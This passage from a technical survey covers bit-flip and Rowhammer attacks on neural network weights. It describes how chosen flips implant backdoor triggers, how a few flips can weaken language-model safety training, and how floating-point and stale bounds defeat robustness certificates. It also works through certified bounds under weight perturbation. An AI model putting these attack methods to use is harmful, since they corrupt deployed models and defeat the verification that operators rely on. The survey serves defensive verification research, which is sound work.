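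Program code sits in the same memory as the weights. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, examined OpenBLAS, a mathematics library that many networks use for matrix multiplication. The library contains 154,554 conditional jumps, points where the program chooses between two paths. They reversed each jump in turn and ran an image classifier. Accuracy fell for 85 jumps, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout. Reversing the other 99.8% made no difference. In the 85 cases where accuracy fell, the weights in use still equal the verified weights but the machine computes a different function, so a check on the weights alone would miss the fault.

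### Chosen flips

An attacker who knows the weights can estimate which flips would do the most harm. The tool for this is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of test inputs. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same gradient can guide a search for flips that increase it. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta w$, the loss $L$ changes by roughly

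$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w$$

The sign-stripping network shows how the ranking works. Suppose someone wants to make its output as large as possible at $x = 0.5$, and the weight from the first hidden node is stored as 0001 with a scale of 1. The node's activation is 0.5, so the output changes by half as much as the weight. Flipping each of the four bits, from right to left, changes the weight by −1, 2, 4 and −8, and therefore the output by −0.5, 1, 2 and −4. The third bit from the right ranks first, because flipping it raises the output the most, from 0.5 to 2.5. The weight from the other hidden node has no effect at this input, so flipping any of its bits leaves the output unchanged. At $x = -0.5$ the two weights swap roles, so the ranking depends on the test inputs.

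The estimate is less exact in a deep network because a large change can switch ReLUs on or off. A search therefore has to run the network to check promising flips, and it ranks the flips again after each one it keeps.

The early experiments tested single flips. In 2019, Hong and colleagues found that one flip in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight could destroy up to 99% of a network's accuracy, and that nearly half of the weights were vulnerable to a flip that caused a serious loss. They found no such weights in a network quantised to eight bits, so quantisation seemed to offer good protection.

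Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed that this protection fails against a sequence of chosen flips. Later attacks gave the attacker more control over the outcome. Rakin and colleagues, in *T-BFA*, made networks classify images of one class as another. *TBT* (2020), by Rakin, He and Fan, implanted a trigger, which is a small pattern chosen by the attacker. The network behaves almost normally until an input contains the pattern, and then it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) implanted a trigger with a single flip in networks with 32-bit weights, using an attack called OneFlip.

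| Work | Network | Flips used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bit-Flip Attack* | ResNet-18, ImageNet photographs | 13 of 93 million bits | Accuracy falls from 69.8% to 0.1% |
| *T-BFA* | ResNet-18, ImageNet photographs | 27 of 88 million bits | All images of hens become "goose"; overall accuracy is 59.35% |
| *TBT* | ResNet-18, small images in ten classes | 84 of 88 million bits | Near-normal accuracy on ordinary inputs; 92% of triggered inputs get the attacker's label |
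| OneFlip | Several 32-bit image classifiers | 1 bit | Accuracy on ordinary inputs falls by 0.06% on average; 99.6% of triggered inputs get the attacker's label |

For comparison, Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in the first of these networks and lost less than 1% of its accuracy. An implanted trigger is hard to notice because it causes almost no change in accuracy on ordinary inputs. In language models, a few chosen flips can weaken the safety training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests.

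All four attacks assume that the attacker knows the exact weights and can flip exactly the chosen bits. Most also need suitable test data. Abumandour and colleagues list several later attacks that relax some of these requirements. One works with only some of the weight bits and no data, and another ranks the bits of a public model with the same architecture and flips the same positions in the victim. Storing weights with fewer bits also makes the search harder. According to figures they cite, the method of *Bit-Flip Attack* needs 28 flips on average to ruin ResNet-20, a small network, but 541 if each weight has only one bit.

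### Flips in real graphics memory

Most of the chosen-flip papers simulate the flips or induce them in the main memory of ordinary processors. Lin and colleagues induced them in graphics memory. They used four of their eight flips on the NVIDIA A6000 to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Each vulnerable cell has a fixed place in memory, so the weight it affects depends on where the network is loaded. They tried 50 placements for each combination of flip and network and reported the worst result.

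Two of the four flips landed on the highest exponent bit of a weight. In the worst placement, either one cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, from 80.26% to below 0.1%, and the other four networks did no better. Eight attempts at placing a flip were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average. The other two flips landed in fraction bits and never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. None of the eight flips could reach the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack failed on networks in that format, though Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find a suitable memory cell.

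The attack also requires that the attacker and victim take turns running programs on the same GPU and have data in the same memory bank. The software that manages memory must immediately reassign freed space to the next program, and error correction must be off, which is the default for this type of card. Customers do not share a bank on services that give each of them a separate part of the memory or a whole GPU.

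Eight flips on one card left it unclear whether the problem was common. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 cards for six hours each, again with error correction off. It found flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards, averaging 1,032 per gigabyte and ranging from 233 to 4,051. The method of Lin and colleagues averaged only 44 per gigabyte on the same cards. The difference therefore came mostly from better technique, and the low count in the earlier paper was weak evidence that the hardware was safe. Eight cards of a newer model with a different memory type showed no flips.

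In a direct comparison on one card, 347 of their 379 flips turned a 0 into a 1, which is more dangerous for floating-point weights than turning a 1 into a 0.

Hu and colleagues used bit flips to alter the tables that translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. This gave an ordinary program read and write access to all the memory of the GPU and its host computer, in 63 seconds on average. An attacker with that access can overwrite any weight with any value. A fault model that allows one or two flips per weight still describes the first step of such an attack, but it doesn't limit how much the attacker can then change the weights.

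### CoarseHammer and the high-precision tensors

Quantised networks contain high-precision tensors as well as eight-bit weights like those that protected Hong and colleagues' network from single flips. The CoarseHammer attack of Abumandour and colleagues targets the high-precision tensors. To measure where flips do damage, they first flipped one random bit at a time in each tensor of six quantised networks for images and audio, recorded the squared change in the network's raw scores, and averaged over 200 trials per tensor. A flip in the median bias tensor caused 65 to 12,000 times as much squared change as a flip in the median eight-bit tensor. In ResNet18, the median loss of accuracy was 75 points for one flip in a high-precision tensor and zero for one flip in a quantised weight.

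Random flips rarely hit these tensors. When the group spread 64 flips over all parameter bits, median accuracy hardly changed in five of the six networks. The sixth, a speech model called DS-CNN, fell to chance accuracy in a third of the runs. It keeps 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit tensors, which is an unusually large share. Four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, whose eight-bit weights hold more than 99.96% of the bits, fell to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs.

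The group then flipped random bits in the high-precision tensors only. The six smaller networks fell to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and the language models did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5%. The most resistant model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took a median of 24 flips in the runs where it fell to chance. Storing the ordinary weights in four or six bits instead of eight made little difference, because the biases and normalisation weights stayed in high precision.

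Continued training gave two of the six networks some protection. The group retrained all six for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. ResNet18 and ResNet50 partly recovered between flips, but their average accuracy still dropped from about 95% to 16.4% and 24.6%, respectively. The other four networks fell to chance accuracy in every run.

An attacker who will accept any bit in these tensors is also much more likely to find suitable memory. Suppose one memory cell in 100 million is weak enough to flip, and the attacker can examine one gigabyte, or 262,144 pages of four kilobytes. The chance that some page has a weak cell at one exact position is about $262{,}144 \times 10^{-8} = 0.0026$. For 28 exact positions, the chance is about $2 \times 10^{-113}$. If any bit of the high-precision tensors will do, the chance is at least 0.948 for each of the six networks. Hu and colleagues'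 A6000 cards averaged about 12 weak cells per 100 million bits, so assuming only one is cautious for memory of that type.

In simulations at the lowest rate of weak cells, CoarseHammer reduced networks to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks that search for specific bits never did. The gap is partly due to this strict definition of success. When an attack only has to remove a tenth of the accuracy, one of the earlier attacks did better than CoarseHammer in 4 of 24 combinations of network and memory quality.

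Abumandour and colleagues also carried out the attack on a desktop computer with current software and a built-in Rowhammer countermeasure. After the median attack, the four language models scored 25% on a multiple-choice exam, the same as guessing. Of the five smaller networks with reported results, four ended near chance and ResNet50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. The attacker must run a program on the victim's machine and know the network's architecture, but does not need the weights, training data or administrator rights. The targeted tensors must be in main memory, so the Rowhammer attack does not apply to a chip that keeps them in its own internal memory.

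The group tested two defences designed for faults in networks. Range restriction records the largest activation each layer produces on normal data and clips anything above it. It left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged on all six networks. An integer-only network already clips its activations to a fixed range, and in 91% of the layers the new limits were identical to the old ones. A flipped bias pushes a whole channel to the limit, which clipping permits. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5% but left it at 96.8% or more on the other five.

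The other defence, a shadow model, is a smaller network that processes the same inputs. If the two networks disagree, the system runs the main one again, which can correct a transient error but not a flipped weight. The group flipped 20 bits in each network, since both have high-precision tensors and run on the same machine. The system then flagged more than 96% of inputs, up from a 9% false-alarm rate before the attack, but could not restore the correct answers. The alarms would still have given an operator ample warning to stop the system and reload the weights.

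### Average and worst-case flips

Averages over random flips help estimate how often cosmic rays or ageing chips will cause problems, but they are much less useful for a proof that must cover every fault in a fault model, because a single harmful flip makes the claim false.

If each of the 26 collapses in the OPT-125M experiment came from a single critical bit, the collapse rate implies about 180 critical bits among some 680 million. A random flip would then have about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting one. Researchers running a standard campaign of 1,537 single flips would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding even one, and would almost certainly report that flips in this model are harmless.

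Sets of flips are even harder to sample. There are about $6 \times 10^{93}$ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so no random campaign would find a set like the one that ruined ResNet-18. The gradient search found it quickly, but it only shows that the worst case is at least this bad. On four of the networks in the CoarseHammer study, the search method from 2019 needed 6 to 19 flips to reach chance accuracy, while random flips in the high-precision tensors needed a median of 2 to 4. Researchers had left those tensors out for years because they considered them too small for an attacker to hit.

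## Why a certificate does not carry over to changed weights

Testing a sample of bit flips and inputs cannot show that a certificate still holds for the changed weights, but in a very small network one can work through every possible flip by hand.

### Every single-bit flip in a small network

The four-bit network of Zhang and colleagues, which came up earlier at one input, takes two numbers and has two hidden nodes and two classes. The scale is 1/10 in the hidden layer and 1/7 in the output layer, and all biases are 0. The hidden nodes compute

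$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.7x_1 - 0.3x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2)$$

and the two classes score

$$s_1 = \frac{-7h_1 + 0h_2}{7}, \quad s_2 = \frac{6h_1 - h_2}{7}$$

Suppose the property is that class 1 scores higher than class 2 whenever both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval bounds prove it. The sum in hidden node 1 lies between −1.1 and −0.9, so its ReLU outputs 0. Hidden node 2 outputs between 0.9 and 1.1. Class 1 therefore scores 0 and class 2 scores between −0.157 and −0.129, so the margin is at least 0.129 for all such inputs.

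The eight weights take up 32 bits. For each flip, the table shows the resulting integer and the smallest margin left anywhere in the box. The flips run from the rightmost bit to the sign bit.

| Weight | Stored integer | After each flip | Smallest margin after each flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | −7 | −8, −5, −3, 1 | 0.129 each time |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | −3 | −4, −1, −7, 5 | 0.129 each time |
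| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | 3 | 2, 1, 7, −5 | 0.116, 0.103, 0.180, 0.011 |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ | 7 | 6, 5, 3, −1 | 0.116, 0.103, 0.077, 0.023 |
| $h_1$ to class 1 | −7 | −8, −5, −3, 1 | 0.129 each time |
| $h_2$ to class 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, −8 | 0.257, 0.386, 0.643, **−1.1** |
| $h_1$ to class 2 | 6 | 7, 4, 2, −2 | 0.129 each time |
| $h_2$ to class 2 | −1 | −2, −3, −5, 7 | 0.257, 0.386, 0.643, **−1.1** |

Class 1 still wins everywhere in the box after 30 of the 32 flips. Sixteen flips change nothing there, because they hit weights going into or out of hidden node 1, which stays off. Another seven raise the smallest margin, and seven lower it but leave it positive. The remaining two break the property. They hit the sign bits of the output weights 0 and −1, although the weight of 0 contributes nothing to the original network. Either flip puts class 2 ahead by at least 0.9 at every input in the box.

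The four biases add another 16 bits if the machine stores them in the same format. Four of those flips also break the property, so six of the 48 possible flips break it in total. One of the four raises the bias of class 2 by 1/7. Class 1 then wins only where $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ is greater than 1, which is half of the box. A test at (1.05, 1.05) would still give the right answer.

### False, unproved or provable again

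After a flip, the property may be false, as it is after either of the two sign-bit flips. It may also still be true and be just as easy to prove. Interval bounds give a new proof for each of the 30 harmless flips in this box.

A bit flip can also leave a property true but stop the original method from proving it. In the same network, suppose both inputs range from 0.775 to 1.225. Interval bounds prove the property for the original weights, with a margin of at least 0.111. If the sign bit of the hidden weight −3 flips, the weight becomes 5. Hidden node 1 can then become active in one corner of the input box, where it outputs up to 0.07. The smallest true margin is 0.026, so the network still chooses class 1 throughout the box. But the interval lower bound is −0.019, which is too low to prove the property, because it combines the largest value of $h_1$ with the smallest value of $h_2$, and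 no single input produces both.

Splitting the box at $x_2 = 1$ solves the problem. In the lower half, hidden node 1 stays off and the margin is at least 0.111. In the upper half, $h_2$ is at least 0.9325, which raises the bound to 0.003, just enough to complete the proof.

All of this new work requires knowing which bit flipped. The hardware often doesn't report a flip, and then the operator still has the old certificate and no reason to run a verifier again. A later section explains proofs that avoid this problem by covering a set of possible flips in advance.

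### How large the margin has to be

Let $c$ be the correct class and $j$ any wrong one. The gap between their scores is

$$g_j(x;\theta) = s_c(x;\theta) - s_j(x;\theta)$$

Suppose a flip changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The gap then drops by

$$d_j(x) = g_j(x;\theta) - g_j(x;\theta')$$

The property survives exactly when $g_j(x;\theta) > d_j(x)$ for every wrong class $j$ and every input $x$ in the region. This is the requirement that the new gap be positive, rearranged to separate the original network's lead from the drop caused by the flip. In a simpler test, the property survives if the smallest margin in the region exceeds the largest drop. If no score moves by more than $\Delta$, no gap can drop by more than $2\Delta$, so a margin above $2\Delta$ is enough.

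In the small network, the flip that turns the hidden weight 3 into −5 lowers $h_2$ by $0.8x_1$, so the gap drops by at most 0.88/7, or 0.126. The smallest margin before the flip was 0.129, so the property still holds. The sign-bit flip in the weight of 0 lowers the gap by $8h_2/7$. This is eight times the margin of $h_2/7$ at every input, so a smaller box would not restore the property.

A certificate usually contains neither the smallest margin nor the largest drop in margin that a fault can cause. It establishes only that the margin is positive. A mixed-integer solver can compute the smallest margin with more computation. The largest drop depends on how later layers pass on the error and on the fault model, which the original query does not include.

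### A large input radius is a different kind of protection

A large certified region does not guarantee that a network can tolerate a changed weight, as the small network shows. Its original weights assign every pair of positive inputs to class 1, so a verifier could certify the box from 0.01 to 1.99, which is almost ten times as wide in each direction. Both sign-bit flips still move every input in that larger box to class 2.

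The larger box's certificate is easier to break. Changing the hidden weight from −7 to 1 is harmless in the small box, but at the input (1.9, 0.1) in the larger box, it switches on hidden node 1 with a value of 0.16. Class 1 then scores −0.16 and class 2 scores 0.046, so the label changes. The survival condition must hold at every certified input, and a larger region has more inputs where it can fail.

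A network whose scores come only from its output biases gives every input the same label, so its certified radius is infinite, but one bit flip in a bias can change the order of the scores. The input radius is large when the scores change slowly with the input, but how fast they change with a weight depends mainly on the activation that the weight multiplies and the layers that follow.

### Randomised smoothing before and after a flip

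The certified radius in the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues depends on $p_A$ and $p_B$, which bound how often the network picks the winning class and the runner-up on noisy copies of the input. If a bit in a weight flips after these bounds are estimated, the radius still applies only to the original network.

Some of the certificate can be saved if the two networks rarely disagree. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, wanted to avoid repeating the whole procedure each time an engineer compresses a network. Suppose the old and new networks give different answers on at most a fraction $\zeta$ of the noisy copies. The winning class then loses at most $\zeta$ of the votes and any rival gains at most $\zeta$, so the radius formula for the new network becomes

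$$R' = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B + \zeta)\right)$$

as long as $p_A - \zeta$ is still at least $p_B + \zeta$. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, a disagreement of 1% reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.61 and a disagreement of 10% reduces it to 0.42. At 40%, nothing is left.

Ugare and colleagues tested the idea on quantised and pruned networks. Their average bound on the disagreement was between 0.6% and 1%, both for eight-bit weights and for removing the smallest tenth of the weights. The theorem applies whatever the reason the networks differ, so it also covers bit flips, but flips can make $\zeta$ far larger. A flip that makes a classifier give one wrong label to every input changes at least 90% of the votes in the example above. An implanted trigger could leave $\zeta$ tiny around ordinary images but make it large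 around images that contain the trigger, so an estimate made on one image can't be relied on for another.

The estimate also requires running the original and the changed network on the same noisy copies of the input. An operator who suspects a flip and has a good copy of the weights would do better to reload those weights.

A smoothing certificate computed after the flip is valid for the corrupted network, because the guarantee, as Rosenfeld and colleagues state it, covers all classifiers. But it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same near this input, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose a flip makes the network answer "goose" to every input, including 100,000 noisy copies of an image of a hen. At 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is then at least 0.99993. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_B$ set to $1 - p_A$, the certified radius is about 1.9, three times that of the healthy network. Someone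 who watched only the certified radius would think the network had improved, but testing on labelled images would expose the fault.

The voting does not average out a flipped weight either, because the wrong value in memory is used to compute all of the thousands of votes, whereas an error in a single computation spoils only one.

### Lipschitz certificates

Another family of certificates limits how fast the scores can change with the input. If the gap between two scores has a Lipschitz bound $L$, moving the input by a distance $e$ changes the gap by at most $eL$. If the correct class's score exceeds every wrong class's score by more than $eL$, all inputs within distance $e$ get the same label.

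Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, build such a certifier for fully connected ReLU networks. For layers with weight matrices $M_1, \dots, M_n$, the bound for classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$L_{i,j} = \|M_n[j] - M_n[i]\| \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \|M_k\|_{\mathrm{op}}$$

Here $M_n[j]$ is the row of output weights for class $j$, and the operator norm $\|M_k\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The formula has no term for the ReLUs because they never increase the distance between two signals. The program computes these bounds once and reuses them for each output, so each check takes very little compute.

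In the small network, the hidden matrix has an operator norm of exactly 1 and the two output rows differ by a vector of length 1.863, so $L = 1.863$. At the input (1, 1) the margin is 0.143, so the certified radius is $0.143/L = 0.077$. The nearest input where class 1 loses its lead is 1.31 away. The certified radius is much smaller than this distance because $L$ also covers slopes that occur only where hidden node 1 is on.

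A single flip changes one entry of one matrix by $\Delta w$ and can raise that matrix's operator norm by up to $|\Delta w|$, but the stored bound does not change. After the sign-bit flip in the output weight of 0, the network labels (1, 1) as class 2 with a margin of 1. The correct bound is now 2.109, which gives a radius of 0.47, but the stored bound gives 0.54. Both radii are much larger than the original 0.077, so the certifier certifies the wrong label over a much wider area than it did the right one.

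An outdated bound can also produce a false certificate. Take a two-class network whose gap is $wx$, with $w$ stored as the integer 1 and a scale of 0.5. At $x = 1$, the gap and the bound are both 0.5, so dividing the gap by the bound gives a radius of 1. This radius is exact because the label changes at $x = 0$. If the second bit from the right flips, the stored integer becomes 3, and $w$ and the gap both become 1.5. Dividing the new gap by the old bound gives a radius of 3, but the label still changes at $x = 0$. The input −0.5 is a counterexample because it is 1.5 away and has a different label.

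Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the code meets its specification. The specification takes the matrices as given. The proof does not cover bit flips in the matrices after the program has read them, or in the stored value of $L$. If a flip makes $L$ too small, every later certificate may overstate the network's robustness, even when the network is intact.

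### Networks trained to resist changed inputs

Engineers often make networks more robust through adversarial training, in which the training data includes images altered to fool the network. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) tested whether such networks also tolerate damaged weights better. They used a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits and forced a growing share of its weights to zero, in steps of 10% up to 80%.

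Without faults, the adversarially trained network classified 98.35% of ordinary images correctly and 91.17% of images attacked with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. But its accuracy started to fall at lower fault rates than that of a normally trained network, and the two clearly diverged once more than 20% of the weights were zero. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training places the boundary between classes in a position that is good against changed inputs but fragile when weights fail. They also cite earlier work by Tsai and colleagues that found the same weakness in fully connected networks.

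The experiment also tested pruning, which removes the smallest weights and retrains the rest. Accuracy under faults showed no clear trend with the amount of pruning, even though each remaining weight matters more in a pruned network. With 40% of the weights at zero, average accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% for the one with 40% of its weights pruned and 72% for the one with 80% pruned. At 80% faults, accuracy was close to guessing for all of them.

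These averages come from five runs each, and the unpruned result at 40% faults has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so which weights failed evidently mattered as much as how many. The faults also differ from most bit flips. Setting a weight to zero changes it by no more than its own size, while a flip can enlarge it, and a few flips would damage far fewer than 40% of the weights. Although the study computed no certificates, it is evidence against assuming that a network protected from changed inputs is also protected from changed weights, and the survival condition gives no reason to expect that it would be.

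### Quantisation can make or break a certificate

Quantisation, like a bit flip, can make a deployed network differ from the one in the proof. It changes almost every weight slightly and also rounds the results of calculations. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that a property proved at high precision may not hold at lower precision, and that adding bits can make a network less robust.

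The example contains a chain of three nodes. The first halves its input, the second subtracts the result from 1, and the third multiplies that by 1.5 to give the final score. For an input of 1.5, the exact results are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.375, which can all be stored with three binary digits after the point. With two digits, the chip cuts the last result down to 0.25. With one digit, it cuts the first result to 0.5, which makes the second 0.5, and it then cuts the third from 0.75 to 0.5. A rival class with a score of 0.3 would therefore win only in the two-digit version. All the weights are exact at every precision used here, so rounding during the calculation is enough to change the answer.

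Giacobbe and colleagues checked a digit classifier with 890 nodes, quantised to between six and ten bits, using a solver that models the integer arithmetic exactly. Reluplex, which verifies the real-number network, sometimes gave the wrong verdict for the quantised one, and did so more often as the number of bits fell.

Rounding a weight to the nearest quantisation step changes it by at most half a step, far less than the worst bit flip does. An engineer can also verify the quantised network before deploying it.

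### Floating-point execution

For a certificate to survive rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic, the margin must likewise exceed the largest drop they can cause. These errors are usually tiny, but any positive margin is enough for a certificate, so an attacker can look for inputs where the margin is smaller than the error.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) construct images that a network misclassifies inside regions the verifier has certified. They first darken an image until the verifier can only just prove it robust, so that darkening it by a further fraction of about $10^{-7}$ would make the proof fail. They then use the verifier to find the allowed variation of that image with the smallest margin. Finally, they make random changes of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to its pixels until rounding errors make the real program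 misclassify it. They tried five ways of computing a convolution on ordinary processors and GPUs, and had to search for counterexamples separately for each because the rounding errors differ.

Other kinds of certificate have similar problems. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples inside certified radii even for linear models, where the radius formula is exact. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) finds that rounding can invalidate smoothing certificates and warns that a dishonest company could use this to fake certificates on a known test set. Tobler and colleagues found faults in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which left the network's behaviour the same but triggered a bug that made the certifier compute a bound that was far too small.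 The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust within a distance of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. The same method also worked when the certifier rounded very small weights to a bound of zero.

These problems have remedies. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* proposes interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, the smoothing paper offers a sound procedure for images with almost no overhead, and Tobler and colleagues compute their bounds with exact fractions. A verifier can also analyse the actual program instead of an idealised network, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common file formats for networks omit details this requires, such as the order of operations.

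The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. A GPU that splits a sum among many parallel units may use a different order each time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish between theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact real-number output, and practical soundness, which concerns any output the deployed machine can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness.

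They also use the difference in an attack, building networks that detect the precision or order of operations from sums like these and change their behaviour only on a chosen kind of machine. The verifiers they tested certified the idealised network and missed the hidden behaviour.

Jia and Rinard mention integer or fixed-point arithmetic as a way to close the rounding gap, as do Szász and colleagues. Integer sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow, and Giacobbe and colleagues show that a solver can model them exactly. This closes the gap but leaves the network exposed to bit flips, and integer-only networks often contain the wide biases that CoarseHammer exploits.

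Checking the stored weights would not reveal the hidden behaviour in the attack of Szász and colleagues, just as it would not reveal the reversed jumps in OpenBLAS. Only a proof that also covers the machine's arithmetic can rule out the hidden behaviour.

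## Certificates that let every weight move a little

A proof can allow for changed weights in advance if it treats each weight as an interval instead of a constant. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the fault model contains every set of weights that stays close to the verified one:

$$F(\theta) = \{\theta' : |\theta'_i - \theta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every weight } i\}$$

All the weights may move at once, and each layer may have its own tolerance. The certificate holds as long as every weight stays inside its interval at runtime, whatever its exact value.

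### One layer with interval weights

Ordinary bound propagation multiplies an interval of activations by a fixed weight. Here it multiplies an interval by an interval. If a weight lies within $\varepsilon$ of $w$ and an activation lies within $r$ of $a$, their product lies within $|w|r + \varepsilon|a| + \varepsilon r$ of $wa$. For a node with bias $b$, the sum therefore lies within

$$\sum_k \left(|w_k| r_k + \varepsilon |a_k| + \varepsilon r_k\right)$$

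of $\sum_k w_k a_k + b$. This formula is safe but sometimes too wide. If a weight and an activation both lie between 1 and 3, their product lies between 1 and 9, but the formula gives −1 to 9. Multiplying the endpoints directly avoids that loss.

In the small four-bit network, both inputs again lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and every weight can now move by up to a quarter of a step, which is 0.025 in the hidden layer and about 0.036 in the output layer. The sum in hidden node 1 is at most −0.855, so the node stays off, and hidden node 2 outputs between 0.855 and 1.155. Class 1 then scores at least −0.041 and class 2 at most −0.092, so class 1 wins by at least 0.050 for every input in this range and every choice of weights within these limits.

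The true smallest margin is 0.061. The bound is lower because it uses the largest value of $h_2$ for one class and the smallest for the other. For the same reason, the interval proof succeeds only up to a tolerance of about 0.41 steps, while the property holds up to half a step. At half a step, the output weights 0 and −1 can both become −0.5, which makes the classes tie.

This kind of loss grows with depth. Suppose each node in a layer has 50 incoming weights of size 0.1. If every incoming activation is uncertain by $r$, the node's sum is uncertain by $5r$, before counting the uncertainty in its own weights. After three such layers the factor is 125. Interval propagation treats the activations as independent, so it misses the cancellation between positive and negative weights that would remove much of the change in the real network.

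### The largest tolerance for one input

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, look for the largest tolerance at which a network keeps its label on one fixed input. They treat fully connected ReLU networks and start with changes in a single layer. Nothing before that layer changes, so the activations $a$ that enter it are known numbers. In the layers that follow, they enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If a node's sum $t$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

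$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,t \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(t-l)$$

Combining these lines layer by layer gives bounds on each score that are linear in the changed weights. The worst case of a linear function over a box has a simple formula. For the correct class $c$ it is

$$s_c \;\ge\; \underline{s}_c - \varepsilon\,\|\Omega_c\|_1\,\|a\|_1$$

where $\underline{s}_c$ is the linear lower bound at the original weights, $\Omega_c$ lists how strongly that bound depends on each node of the changed layer, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Upper bounds for the wrong classes have the same form with a plus sign. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds all of these upper bounds, the certificate holds. A bisection search then finds the largest $\varepsilon$ that passes.

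In the small network at the input (1, 1), this method gives a tolerance of 0.5 for the hidden weights, or five steps, which is the exact limit. Hidden node 1 stays off for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, so the method ignores it.

When weights in several layers may change, Weng and colleagues combine this analysis with interval propagation. The lower bound printed in their paper adds one of the $\varepsilon$ terms that it should subtract.

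Their experiments show that the bounds loosen quickly. For a ten-layer classifier of handwritten digits, they compared the certified tolerance of each of the last four layers with the weight changes made by a real attack, which causes chosen images to get wrong labels while most others keep their labels.

| Changed layer | Certified tolerance | Largest weight change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
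| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

The attack needed changes about nine times as large as the certified tolerance in the last layer, and 21,000 times as large in layer 7. Weng and colleagues attribute the shrinking tolerance to looser bounds, but they also conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. Looser bounds fit the numbers much better, since the certified tolerance fell by a factor of about 4,000 while the attack's changes fell by less than half. The attack also had to preserve the labels of other images, so a smaller change might alter the label of a single image.

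Weng and colleagues also used the tolerances to guide quantisation, requiring each rounded weight to stay within a certified distance of the original. Test accuracy on an eight-layer classifier of house numbers rose by around 10%. They usually set the distance to the median tolerance over 100 training images, which is too large to guarantee the label of every image.

### A closed formula for the margin

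Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, give a simpler bound that requires no search. They assume a network without biases whose activation function is never negative, never decreases and never enlarges the difference between two signals. ReLU qualifies. If the weights of layer $N$ move by up to $\varepsilon$ in a network with $L$ layers, the lead of class $c$ over class $j$ drops by at most

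$$d_j(x) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|a\|_1 \left(\prod_{m=N+1}^{L-1} R_m\right) \|W^L_c - W^L_j\|_1$$

Here $a$ holds the activations entering layer $N$, $R_m$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of layer $m$, and $W^L_c$ and $W^L_j$ are the output weights of the two classes. Each node in the changed layer shifts by at most $\varepsilon\|a\|_1$. Every later hidden layer can multiply that shift by up to $R_m$, and the output weights convert it into a change in the lead. If only the last layer's weights move, the bound is $2\varepsilon\|a\|_1$. If all layers move, the bound is the sum of the bounds for the separate layers, computed with the largest activations that the moving weights allow.

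The label is safe if the original lead exceeds this bound for every wrong class. In the small network at (1, 1), the lead is 1/7. For the output layer, the formula gives the exact tolerance, 1/14, or half a step. For the hidden layer, it gives 0.036, but the true limit is 0.5. This tolerance is 14 times too small because the formula counts the large weights leaving hidden node 1, although that node is off.

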